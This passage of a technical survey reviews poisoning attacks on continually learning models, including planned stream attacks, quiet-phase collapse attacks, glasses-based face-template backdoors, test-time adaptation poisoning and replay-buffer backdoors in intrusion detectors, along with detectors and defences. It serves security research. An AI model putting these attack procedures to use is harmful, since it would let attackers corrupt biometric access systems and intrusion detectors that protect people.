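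The greedy attacker counts the benefit of a push for only one round, although most of its effect on the model lasts for many. The planning attacker, who counts the benefit over all those rounds, made large changes at first to move the centres quickly to their targets, then smaller ones to keep them there.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour on real data, in five classification tasks and five clustering tasks of 300 rounds each. The greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack in all ten. In several classification tasks, the planning attacker's running total rose above the others' in the first 50 rounds and then fell below them. In the seven tasks where he could plan 80 rounds ahead, he matched an attacker who knew the future. When he could plan only 20 rounds ahead, he did noticeably worse.

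By contrast, the greedy attacker in Margiotta and colleagues' simulations did almost as well as one who knew the future stream. The gap between the two attackers therefore depends on the set-up, and partly on how much the greedy attacker values his target. In the simplified calculation, if he used a $\lambda$ 100 times as large when choosing each change, the centre would settle at about 2.8. The larger $\lambda$ would exaggerate the current round's benefit to make up for the later rounds he ignores.

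Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by estimating the distribution of the data. If his estimate is off by $\varepsilon$, his total cost exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $9{,}900\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon$. The total cost can never exceed $100\,C_{\max}$, so the bound has no practical meaning unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. In the experiments, planners did far better than the bound alone would suggest.

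A planner who makes the largest changes first would do poorly against a detector that discards suspicious samples. Zhang and colleagues penalize large changes but never reject them. The Boiling Frog attacker has to start small because the current detector filters the next training set. A planner who accounted for such a filter would probably also start small, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

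### Which rounds matter most

The planning attacker can change every sample. Wang and Chaudhuri, whose attacker has only a limited number of changes, compared three ways to choose their positions:

- The incremental attack repeatedly changes whichever sample would currently have the largest effect.
- The interval attack looks for the best unbroken run of samples to change.
- Teach-and-reinforce changes a block at the start to teach the model a false rule, then spreads the remaining changes evenly over the rest of the stream.

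The attack experiments used streams of 400 samples from an artificial dataset, two image collections and a spam collection. The best positions in the stream to attack depended on how the learning rate changed over time and on whether the attacker targeted only the final model or the model at every round.

The formula for displacement as a sum of old pushes helps explain the result. A push at position $i$ is proportional to the learning rate $\eta_i$, and every later update shrinks it:

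$$\text{effect on the last model} \;\propto\; \eta_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j h)$$

The table's second column gives this effect for the 10th sample relative to the 400th. The values were calculated for this report, using a curvature of $h = 1$ and the learning rates that Wang and Chaudhuri used for the image collections. The other columns show where the interval attack concentrated its changes.

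| Learning rate | Effect of 10th sample relative to 400th | Aim: last model | Aim: all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.14 | End | Start |
| Slow decay, as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.22 | End | Start |
| Fast decay, as $1/t$ | 16 | Start | Start |

With a constant learning rate, later clean samples can reverse the effect of early poisoned ones, so an attacker who needs only the final model to be corrupted should inject poisoned samples late. If the learning rate decays quickly, later samples change the model little, so late poisoning does little damage and late clean samples repair little of the earlier damage.

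If the attack is measured across every model, an early change has a larger total effect because it affects all the models that follow. At the constant rate, changing the 10th sample has about 17 times the total effect of changing the 390th.

The constant rate most closely matches the company's intrusion detector, which has to keep adapting. A thief planning one large transfer would do best to inject most of his poison shortly beforehand. One who wants to take data every week would do better to start early and then keep reinforcing the shift. Teach-and-reinforce was the strongest attack overall when all models counted. With a constant rate, it most often used a quarter of its changes in the opening block for the image datasets and three quarters for the other two.

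These results complicate the case for spreading poison evenly. Even spacing was sometimes the best version of teach-and-reinforce, but when only the last model mattered, the incremental and interval attacks did more damage overall, usually with their changes close together. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner did not check the share of unusual samples in each round, so their experiments did not test the main reason to poison slowly, which is to avoid such a check.

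All three attacks did more damage with the fast-decaying learning rate than with the others. They also outperformed an attack that ignored the order of the stream and one that only flipped labels. The attacks generally worked well, except on the artificial dataset.

### A long quiet phase, then collapse

When an attacker changes the labels, as in Margiotta and colleagues' experiments, accuracy can collapse because the model passes the point where its answers reverse. Pang and colleagues produced a collapse another way. In a quiet phase, their attacker prepares the model to react badly to a particular batch of training data, the trigger batch.

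Let $L_{\text{val}}$ be the loss on ordinary test data and $L_S$ the loss on the trigger batch. For a small learning rate $\beta$, one update on the batch changes the test loss to approximately

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \beta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_S(\theta)$$

The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so their dot product is positive and the update lowers the loss. During the quiet phase, the attacker makes the dot product as negative as possible while keeping the first term, the current loss, within a set tolerance. An update on the trigger batch then raises the loss, even if the batch is clean.

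He does this by altering every training batch $S_t$ so that its gradient points as far as possible in the direction of

$$\nabla L(S_t;\theta_t) + \lambda\,\nabla\!\left(\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla L_S\right)$$

The first term is the gradient of the unaltered batch, so following it keeps the model learning normally. Following the second moves the weights to where the trigger batch will do more harm, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Accuracy can remain normal because it depends on the current weights, while the attack changes how the next update will affect them.

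The effect also appeared when the attacker could alter only the images in an online stream. Without the quiet phase, one update on a clean batch raised accuracy from 83.38% to 84.07%. After the quiet phase, an update on a clean batch lowered accuracy from 80.90% to 76.94% on average. With a poisoned trigger batch and two refinements to the attack, accuracy fell from 81.34% to 69.35%.

The much larger fall from 82.09% to 27.66% came from Pang and colleagues' simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute model updates on their own data and send them to a server. They let the attacker manipulate the updates directly, within a size limit. The falls of about 4 to 12 points are a better guide to what an attacker might achieve with samples alone.

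Lengthening the quiet phase made the final update more harmful. The table shows accuracy after that update in the federated simulation.

| Updates in the quiet phase | Clean trigger batch | Poisoned trigger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.12% | 68.68% |
| 200 | 63.02% | 34.36% |
| 500 | 41.71% | 15.59% |

The operator therefore sees accuracy collapse suddenly, even though the harm that the trigger batch would do has been growing throughout the quiet phase.

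In the image-altering version with an optimised trigger batch, the final update lowered accuracy by 12.03 points when the attacker could alter every sample, and by about half that, 6.23 points, when he could alter only 10%. Both figures are for an attacker who knows the model's weights at every step and which batch will serve as the trigger. Pang and colleagues also stopped the quiet phase early if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%, to keep the preparation hidden. Other researchers have since built a detector specifically for this attack.

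### Poison that accumulates during one training run

Poisoned samples can accumulate with little visible effect even when no attacker is waiting to trigger a collapse. In *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*, Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that recognise people by their irises. Their attacker can change the training images stored in the computer's memory between epochs (complete passes through the training data). The attacker needs access to the machine that trains the network but doesn't need to know the network's design.

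After an epoch, he picks 5% to 20% of the images at random and either covers part of each with a patch from another eye image or replaces the whole image with another one from the training set. The labels stay the same. Earlier changes remain in place, so the poison share grows. If he picks 20% of the images after every epoch, about 87% will have been altered at least once by the tenth and last epoch. At 5%, the figure is about 37%. (These two shares are an original calculation.)

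The networks still recognised people nearly as well as before. Their F-scores, which combine missed and false identifications, fell by 1.2% to 1.9% on average, depending on the network. The probability they gave to their chosen answer fell more, by as much as 24.88%. Poisoning after every epoch had a larger effect than poisoning once, which would have lowered this probability by only 5% in the worst case.

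The loss of accuracy was probably small because the altered images don't all push the networks towards the same wrong answer. They reduce confidence without changing many answers. A slow attacker who wants a detector to accept one kind of traffic would choose samples that all push the same way. The experiment also took place entirely before deployment, with no new clean data arriving between epochs.

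### Which results can be compared

The table lists the measured effects with the attackers' shares and the number of rounds. For Kloft and Laskov, it gives the theoretical limit at a share of 5%.

| Attack | Attacker's share | Rounds | Effect | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week of chaff, Rubinstein and colleagues | 10% extra traffic on the route | 1 week | Missed floods rise from 4% to 24% | Single jump |
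| Boiling Frog, Rubinstein and colleagues | Volume up 5% from week to week | 3 weeks | Missed floods rise from 4% to 50% | Rising with the dose |
| Chronic poisoning, Li and colleagues | 7%, with an unclear base | 15 retrainings | Accuracy falls by 12 to 56 points | Mostly steady decline |
| Centroid, Kloft and Laskov | 5% of samples | Unlimited | Centre moves at most 0.053 radii on average | Levels off |
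| Planned attack, Zhang and colleagues | Every sample | 500 updates | Attacker's cost is 65% lower than without an attack | Fast rise, then steady |
| Online images, Pang and colleagues | 10% or 100% in the quiet phase | Quiet phase plus 1 update | Accuracy falls by 6 or 12 points in the last update | Quiet, then a drop |
| Federated updates, Pang and colleagues | Up to 100% in the quiet phase | 1,000 updates plus 1 | Accuracy falls from 82.09% to 27.66% in the last update | Quiet, then collapse |
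| Iris images, Al-qudah and colleagues | 5% to 20% picked per round | Up to 10 epochs | F-score falls by 1.2% to 1.9% on average | Little visible change |

Wang and Chaudhuri are missing because they varied the share of poisoned samples in a stream of fixed length, not the number of rounds.

The number of rounds doesn't show which attack is faster, because the studies define a round differently. In the Boiling Frog study, a round is a week with 2,016 measurements, while in the experiments by Pang and colleagues it is a single gradient update on 100 images. A 5% increase in traffic volume is also not the same as control over 5% of the training samples, because an attacker can spread a small volume of chaff over many measurements.

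The studies also measure error in different ways. The Boiling Frog figures count missed floods on the route the attacker poisoned, while the accuracy figures average over all test samples. Zhang and colleagues' cost also includes the effort of changing samples, so a 65% lower cost doesn't mean 65% more errors.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the learner and the measure of damage stay the same. They support the claims that a planned attack can do far more damage than a greedy one, that a quiet phase can make one later update much more harmful, and that chaff can seriously weaken a PCA detector while hardly affecting a more robust one.

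None of the steadily worsening curves shows the effect of an attacker who controls a small, constant share of a stream that also brings in fresh clean data every round. The Boiling Frog attacker injects more poison over time, and Li and colleagues' operator receives no new clean samples. For a constant share, the best guide is still Kloft and Laskov's theory and simulations, in which the displacement levels off, but the clean data their detector accepts always pulls it back. A direct test would use a detector on which clean data has a weaker pull, keep the attacker's share and the supply of clean data fixed, run for hundreds of rounds, and record the errors on the attacker's own kind of traffic after each round.

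## What happens when the model labels its own training data?

Clean samples can pull a displaced boundary back only if their labels are right. A self-labelling model uses its own predictions as labels, so an input that a displaced boundary misclassifies enters the next update with the wrong label. Intrusion detectors such as AOC-IDS train partly on their own predictions, and some face-recognition systems and image classifiers do the same after deployment.

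### Two rounds of wrong labels

This example uses invented numbers to trace the loop through two rounds. Suppose the company's detector uses only the share of a connection's traffic that leaves the company. Every weekend, it labels the week's connections with its current boundary, then sets the new boundary halfway between the highest share it labelled normal and the lowest share it labelled an attack. Ordinary traffic reaches 0.40 and the known data thefts start at 0.60, so the boundary is at 0.50.

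In the first round, the attacker sends a connection at 0.49. The model labels it normal, and the boundary moves to 0.545, halfway between 0.49 and 0.60.

In the second round, the attacker sends nothing, but an unrelated intruder steals data with a connection at 0.53. The displaced boundary labels normal a connection that the original would have caught, so the next boundary is at 0.565, halfway between 0.53 and 0.60. With the correct label, the boundary would have moved back to 0.465, halfway between 0.40 and 0.53.

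The loop needs inputs in the gap between the two classes. If nobody had sent anything between 0.40 and 0.60 in the second week, the boundary would have returned to 0.50. The loop can also start without an attacker. If an unusually large but harmless backup at 0.51 arrives while the boundary is at 0.50, the detector labels it an attack and moves the boundary down to 0.455. It will then raise false alarms on similar backups and learn from those too.

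The earlier formula for the displacement $d_t$ can include this effect. Suppose that for every unit of displacement, the wrong labels shift the point towards which clean data pull the model by $\kappa$ units. Then

$$d_{t+1} = \left[1-\eta h(1-\kappa)\right]d_t - \eta p\,q_t$$

With correct labels, $\kappa$ is 0 and the formula is unchanged. Under a steady push $q$, the displacement now levels off at $pq/(h(1-\kappa))$, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 doubles the distance and a $\kappa$ of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At $\kappa = 1$ the pull disappears, and above 1 any small displacement grows even without an attacker. This simplification is this report's own. In a real model, $\kappa$ would change as the boundary moved through regions with more or less data.

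### A second face in the template

Face-recognition systems store a template, a set of feature vectors that a neural network computed from photos of the user. Because faces look different with age, lighting and facial hair, some systems add new samples to the template after successful logins. Apple's Face ID does this if the image quality is good enough. When such a system accepts a face, it also labels that face as the user's.

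Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed how an attacker could use these updates to get his own face accepted alongside the user's. He wears glasses with coloured frames, and the colours change how the network sees him:

1. He computes colours that leave his feature vector roughly where it would be without the glasses.
2. He changes the colours step by step so that the network places his face closer and closer to the user's, and he keeps the intermediate designs.
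3. He presents himself to the camera in a design that he expects to fall just inside the accepted region. If the system accepts him, it adds the sample to the template, and the region grows towards his real face.
4. He repeats this with new designs until the system accepts him without glasses.

The first accepted sample already lets the attacker in, so the later ones only give him lasting access without a disguise.

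The attacker needs physical access to the camera and one photo of the user that the system would accept. In the main experiments he also knows the network, the type of classifier and the update threshold, but not the template or the exact boundary. To estimate the boundary, he practices the attack on other people whose photos he has and records how much he had to change the glasses before the system accepted him. Lovisotto and colleagues used only ten pairs of people for this estimate, and the system accepted between 79% and 83% of the samples chosen this way, depending on the network.

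They tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims on three networks, adding the glasses to photographs digitally. Each template started with ten photos. An attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The table gives the range across the networks when all stored samples have equal weight. The attempts it lists include rejected ones.

| What the system compares a new face with | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
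|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the template | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Closest sample in the template | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Boundary of a one-class SVM | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

A system that looks for the closest sample is the easiest to attack because every accepted sample creates a new accepted region around itself. Averaging the samples reduces the effect of poisoned ones, but not by much when the template has only ten photos. By Kloft and Laskov's formula for a detector that keeps all its data, ten poisoned samples can move the average of ten clean ones by 0.67 radii, but the average of a hundred clean ones by only 0.09 (this report's calculation). Giving recent samples more weight raised the attacker's success rate against the average after three attempts to between 55% and 86%.

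The user would hardly notice the attack, because the template keeps the old samples and still accepts the user's face. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which reloads a safe model when false alarms rise, would probably not have been triggered. In an earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues, the system discarded old samples as new ones arrived and rejected the real user more than 90% of the time after ten injections.

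An attacker who designed his glasses on a different network succeeded in 5% to 30% of cases after ten attempts. Most failures happened because he never found a design that the target system accepted. He could still rehearse on that system with other people's photos, so he had some information about it.

The experiments probably also favoured the attacker because only his samples entered the template during the attack. In practice, the real user might log in many times between the attacker's attempts. Those logins would pull an average back towards the user, but they wouldn't help a system that looks for the closest sample, because the poisoned samples would still be in the template.

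### Checking the direction of successive updates

Poisoned samples all have to lead towards the attacker's face, so they tend to lie in the same direction from the centre of the template. Lovisotto and colleagues used this to build a detector. For each new sample $x_i$ they compute the difference $\Delta_i = c - x_i$ from the user's centre $c$, then compare it with the next one:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1} = \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

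A value near 1 means two consecutive updates point the same way. If the value exceeds a set threshold, the system removes the samples from the template.

Genuine updates can also point the same way, because someone who grows a beard or starts wearing sunglasses produces a run of similar samples. The researchers therefore tested the detector on over 1.1 million genuine updates, in sequences where the user's age, pose, facial hair or glasses stayed similar. The equal error rate is the share of poisoned updates the detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine ones. It was between 5% and 8% over all sequences, depending on the network, but between 11% and 15% for glasses. A threshold tuned on one network usually worked on another, although in one combination false rejections of genuine updates rose to 14%.

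For the system that compares faces with the template's average, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, with the threshold at the equal error rate. At that point, the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's photos without glasses. A detector that needs two updates is too late for a system that looks for the closest sample, because a single attempt often succeeds there.

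The attacks in this test also consisted of uninterrupted runs of poisoned samples. If the user logged in between two injections, the detector would compare each poisoned sample with a genuine one and might fail to flag the attack. Comparing each update with several earlier ones could help, but it would also make the detector more likely to mistake a genuine change, such as a new beard, for an attack.

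### How a model learns from inputs without labels

Operators use test-time adaptation to help a deployed model cope with conditions its training data did not cover. For example, a model trained on clear photos might adapt to fog. The inputs it learns from during adaptation have no labels, so the model has to get a training signal from the inputs themselves.

One common signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, the entropy is

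$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

TENT, a widely used method, adjusts a small set of the model's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. For two classes, a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33, so lowering the entropy makes the model more confident in the class it already prefers. The update usually helps if that class is right, but it reinforces the mistake if the class is wrong.

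Other methods use two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. In CoTTA, the teacher predicts labels from randomly altered versions of the images, and the student trains to match them. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way toward the student with each update. If the student stayed in one place, the teacher would need about 700 updates to get halfway to it. A short run of bad inputs therefore has little effect on the labels.

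### Three attacks on test-time adaptation

In the three attacks described here, the attacker sends inputs to a shared model to make it misclassify other people's inputs, which he can't see. An earlier white-box attack, DIA, instead used the model's current weights and tailored its poison to the other users' images.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the original training data, but never sees the target model's weights or outputs. To attack TENT, the attacker trains a surrogate model and adds noise to images that makes the surrogate as uncertain as possible about them. To attack TTT, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated, the attacker adds noise that makes this prediction harder.

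Their best-known result is for DUA, which updates only running averages of the network's internal signals. Ten images with random noise were enough to lower accuracy on clean images from 76.20% to 41.83%. DUA is especially vulnerable at the start because it gives the first inputs the most weight. With the experiment's settings, the first ten inputs determine more than half of the running averages. Much later, ten inputs would determine only about 5% (also an original calculation), so an attacker who arrived months after deployment would need far more images.

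Clean inputs in the same stream also reduced the damage. When half of 100 inputs were poisoned, TTT's accuracy on clean images was 88.50% instead of 93.43%. With a fifth of the batches poisoned, TENT lost 2.9 points on clean images and 11.6 points on images with very low contrast.

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who knows the model's design and original weights, as he might with an open-source model, and sees the probabilities the current model gives for his own inputs. After each batch, he trains a surrogate model to match these probabilities, so it follows the target as it changes. In one test on TENT, poison made using the original model raised the error to 38%, while poison made using the updated surrogate raised it to 54%. Full access to the current weights would have raised it to 57%.

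Su and colleagues built two attacks. One makes the model very uncertain by spreading its probabilities evenly over all the wrong classes. The other makes the model confident in a wrong class, and varies that class so that none becomes suspiciously common. Both keep the network's internal signals close to those of ordinary images, which helps the damage carry over to other users' inputs.

*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes the simplest attack, which needs no surrogate model and doesn't alter any images. The attacker has a set of labelled images and sends those of one class to the model, then resends the ones it gets wrong. Many adaptation methods train on random variations of each image, so every wrong answer spreads to a small region around the image. The boundary shifts to include that region in the wrong class, and the model then misclassifies more images of the original class,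 which the attacker can also resend.

| | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Adaptation method, similar training data | Design and original weights | None |
| Outputs the attacker sees | None | Probabilities for his own inputs | Predicted classes for his own inputs |
| What he sends | Images with added noise | Images with added noise, up to 30% of the brightness range | Unaltered images the model got wrong |
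| His share of the inputs | All in the main tests, lower in others | Half in the main tests, 10% or 20% in others | All, for 500 updates |
| Example of damage | DUA's accuracy falls from 76% to 42% | TENT's error rises from 20% to 74% | ROID's error rises from 29% to 47% |

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are unreliable in this literature. Hoang and colleagues call the 2023 attack white-box, although its attacker sees less of the target's behaviour than their own black-box attacker does. The damage figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different models, images and proportions of poisoned data.

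The high shares also limit what we can learn from these experiments about slow poisoning. Su and colleagues' tests at lower shares are more useful. When the attacker controlled 10% of the inputs, TENT's error still rose from 21% to 39%, and at 20% it rose to 62%. The error of EATA, which ignores uncertain inputs, rose from 18% to 22% at a 10% share and to 28% at 20%.

### Which methods resisted

The next table shows the share of other users' images that each method misclassified in experiments by Su and colleagues, where poison made up half of the inputs. The images were small photos with heavy fog, blur, noise or similar corruption, from ten classes (CIFAR-10-C) or a hundred (CIFAR-100-C). The attack figures are for whichever of the two new attacks caused more errors.

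| Method | What limits its updates | 10 classes: no attack / attack | 100 classes: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No updates | 43.8% / 43.8% | 46.2% / 46.2% |
| TENT | Little | 19.7% / 73.9% | 60.3% / 92.1% |
| RPL | A loss less sensitive to wrong labels | 21.0% / 72.4% | 47.1% / 91.7% |
| EATA | Ignores uncertain inputs | 18.0% / 45.2% | 32.2% / 47.3% |
| TTAC | Matches features to the original training data | 17.4% / 34.0% | 31.9% / 34.6% |
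| SAR | Filters out noisy inputs | 18.9% / 26.8% | 31.6% / 56.1% |
| CoTTA | Slow teacher, random resets to original weights | 16.5% / 18.1% | 32.1% / 32.8% |
| ROID | Keeps mixing in the original weights | 16.4% / 19.1% | 29.1% / 32.3% |

CoTTA and ROID lost about three points or less. Both stay close to an older version of the model, so a bad update has less influence on later labels. Even under attack, they made far fewer mistakes than a frozen model, which does not adapt. On ImageNet-C, a larger collection, TENT also made fewer mistakes under attack than the frozen model, with an error rate of 78% compared with 82%. Freezing a model to avoid poisoning could therefore reduce accuracy more than the attack would.

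Su and colleagues also added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on the ten-class images. Without defences, the error rate was 54% under the confident attack and 74% under the uncertain one. Ignoring high-entropy inputs reduced these rates to 46% and 36%. This filter helped much less against the confident attack, which was designed to get past it. Training on random variations of the images reduced the rates to 24% and 20%, and a slow teacher brought both to about 20%, almost the level without an attack.

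Random variations were one of the best defences in these tests, but the attack by Hoang and colleagues depends on them. A likely reason is that the two attacks use different inputs. Carefully computed noise often stops working when an image is rotated or its colours change. A real image that is hard for the model to classify stays hard after such changes, so the variations give the model more wrongly labelled examples to learn from.

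In their main experiments, Hoang and colleagues measured the average error over all classes. CoTTA again resisted best, and its error rose by about 3 points or less on all three image collections. EATA's error rose from 29% to 43% on the hundred-class images, although they describe it as resilient and credit this to its not training on random variations. Leaving out the variations therefore isn't a complete defence. Error rose from 29% to 47% for ROID, which had withstood the noise attacks. On the ten-class images, it rose from 34% to 47% for PeTTA, which the same three researchers had designed for long-running adaptation.

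They then varied a simple adaptation method one part at a time. Stronger random variations increased the damage, while slower updates and labels from the teacher reduced it. Replaying original training data, keeping features close to those of the original classes, and mixing in the original weights all helped, but none removed the risk.

Cong and colleagues tried four defences against their attack on TTT. Three failed: storing colours less precisely, compressing the images, and randomly resizing and padding them. The fourth, adversarial training, adds attack images to the original training data. It stopped the poison from lowering accuracy, but the model was less accurate even before any poisoning, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long.

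### Errors that need no attacker

On the hundred-class images, TENT's adaptation raised the error rate from the frozen model's 46% to 60% even without poison. The attack raised it to 92%, so about 14 points of the total increase came from adaptation and 32 from the attack. On the ten-class images, adaptation lowered the error rate by 24 points before the attack raised it by 54. Comparing the attacked model with the model before deployment would therefore overstate the attack's effect on the hundred-class images and understate it on the ten-class images.

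Some older attacks improved TENT's accuracy on the hundred-class images. One that pushed each image towards a fixed wrong class reduced the error from 60% to 34%. The paper doesn't explain this result. Perhaps the model was so confident about the altered images that it hardly learned from them, and so made fewer of the updates that damage it even without poison.

Hoang and colleagues report a similar case. On the hundred-class images, CoTTA had an error of 39.4% when frozen, 42.6% when it adapted without an attack, and 43.8% under attack. Adaptation alone raised the error by 3.2 points, more than the 1.2 points the attack added.

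In the extreme case, which they call "collapse," a model stops predicting one or more classes whatever the input. In a simulation with two overlapping groups of numbers, they chose only misclassified samples from one group, added random variations, and let the model adapt for 120 steps. The model ended up putting almost everything in the other class. It did not collapse when they added the variations to ordinary samples instead. Reusing misclassified samples without the variations moved the boundary but did not make a class disappear.

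No one has to select the mistakes deliberately. Someone whose photo the system misreads may well submit it again, and if the model learns from every attempt, honest users could gradually strengthen the same error.

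## Does the bias remain after the injection stops?

The displaced boundary may move back after an attacker stops injecting samples, depending on how strongly clean data correct it, how fast the model learns, whether poisoned samples stay in stored data, and whether the model labels its own inputs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses "persistence" for poisoned behaviour that survives defences, further training or a change of task. Here it means that the bias survives further training on clean data.

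### The half-life of a displacement

Suppose each clean round removes a fraction $r$ of the remaining displacement. After $k$ rounds, $(1-r)^k$ of it is left, so the number of rounds it takes to halve is

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

Suppose an attacker has moved the centre $m$ of the invented detector to 1.5, where it misses 31% of attacks, and then stops. If clean samples centred on 0 remove a tenth of the displacement in every round, the half-life is 6.6 rounds. The detector misses about 10% of attacks after seven rounds and 3.2% after 22, close to the original 2.3%. If each round removed only 1%, the half-life would be 69 rounds, or more than a year of weekly updates. (These figures are an original calculation.)

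With a half-life of 69 rounds, 90% of the displacement remains after ten clean rounds, so a short experiment can't distinguish such a slow recovery from no recovery.

In a fine-tuned model, $r$ depends on the learning rate, the number of updates per round and the curvature of the clean loss. In the earlier example of weekly fine-tuning, the bias has a half-life of less than a week in a direction with curvature 1 and 69 weeks in a direction with curvature 0.01. A higher learning rate shortens the half-life, but it also lets the next attacker move the boundary faster.

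A long memory, by contrast, slows the recovery, just as it slowed the attack. In Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector with a window of $n$ samples, each clean sample removes $1/n$ of the remaining displacement once the poison stops, so the half-life is about $0.69n$ samples. If the detector keeps all its data, the displacement halves only when new clean samples have doubled the size of the dataset.

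Hu and Duan give a similar result for models that train on a sequence of tasks. In a direction where the new task's loss has curvature $\gamma$ and the penalty for moving the weights has strength $\lambda$, one clean task leaves a fraction $\lambda/(\gamma+\lambda)$ of the inherited error, on average. A penalty nine times as strong as the curvature therefore means that each task removes 10%. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, the penalty grows with every task. If all tasks are equally informative, an error left at task 10 halves by task 20, but one left at task 100 doesn't halve until task 200. (This too is a calculation from their equations.)

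All these half-lives assume correct labels. If the model labels its own inputs, the fraction of the bias removed per round falls from $r$ to $r(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ again measures how far the wrong labels shift the point towards which clean data pull the model. With $r=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.9$, the half-life rises from 6.6 rounds to 69. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, the model never recovers. Resetting weights to their original values, which helped CoTTA withstand test-time poisoning, pulls the model back without relying on its own labels.

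### When the poison stays in storage

The classifier can't fully recover while its updates still use old poisoned samples. If the company retrains its detector from scratch on the last eight weeks of traffic, the last poisoned connection drops out eight weeks after the attack ends. A replay buffer may hold poisoned samples much longer. If each update replaced a random 2% of the buffer, about half of them would remain after 34 updates.

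*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* describes two attacks on a replay buffer. The detector learned to recognise normal traffic and seven kinds of attack from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. Training had four stages, each covering two of these eight classes. After each stage, the buffer kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the training samples from every class seen so far. The attacker could change the stored samples but had no access to the model.

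In the first attack, he gave every stored sample a wrong label. In the second, he changed the timing features of some stored samples and labelled them normal, so that the detector would accept attacks with the same timing. The table shows final accuracy and the backdoored model's macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections and weights each class equally.

| Share of each class in the buffer | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Macro-F1, backdoor |
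|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.95% | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.53% | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.52% | 99.82% | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.52% | 97.76% | 0.893 |

The wrong labels cancelled the benefit of the buffer, since a model trained without one also ended at 0.52% accuracy, the share of test samples that belong to the last two classes. Any operator would notice such a collapse, but the backdoor hardly changed accuracy. In six of nine measurements, it let through between 95% and 100% of the attacks with the trigger. The other three measurements were between 150% and 220%, which is impossible for a success rate. The paper attributes this to its estimation method, which compared the errors of the poisoned and clean models and sometimes counted the effects of two injections together.

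The experiment doesn't show how long either kind of poisoning lasts, because the attacker tampered with the buffer again after every stage. A test of persistence would need the attacker to change the buffer once and then leave it alone for many updates. The experiment also used only four stages, one dataset and one random seed.

An outsider who can only send traffic would have much less control over the buffer. At the 1% setting, the buffer holds about 5,200 normal connections, so an outsider who had supplied 1% of the normal training traffic would account for about 52 of them.

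### One poisoned task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied image classifiers that store no examples from earlier tasks. Their attacker sees only one task's data, has no access to the model, and knows nothing about earlier or later tasks.

The training images are blurred, but their labels stay correct. One version blurs every class in the task, and the other blurs only half of them, which encourages the model to tell classes apart by the blur instead of by what the images show. The model then trains on two clean tasks.

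The table shows the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, for learning without forgetting (LwF). This method uses the model's previous answers as extra training targets so that the model keeps giving them while it learns a new task.

| Images | Blurred classes | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 |
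| CIFAR-100 | All | −13.3* | −16.2 | −1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Half | −7.1 | −17.4 | −7.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | −10.5 | −24.0 | −7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.9 |

*Calculated from the other averages.

On the two CIFAR datasets, blurring half of the classes harmed later tasks more than blurring all of them, although it altered half as many images. The harm also depended on the method. With EWC on CIFAR-100, accuracy on later tasks changed by less than half a point whether half or all of the classes were blurred.

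In the Tiny ImageNet results, the poisoned model showed almost no recovery relative to an unpoisoned one. Right after the attack that blurred every class, its accuracy on earlier tasks was 47% lower than the unpoisoned model's, and two clean tasks later it was still 46% lower. The gap shrank from 18.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but the unpoisoned model had also forgotten a lot, and its accuracy on those tasks had fallen from 39.8% to 23.0%. Two tasks are too few to show whether the poisoned model would have recovered eventually.

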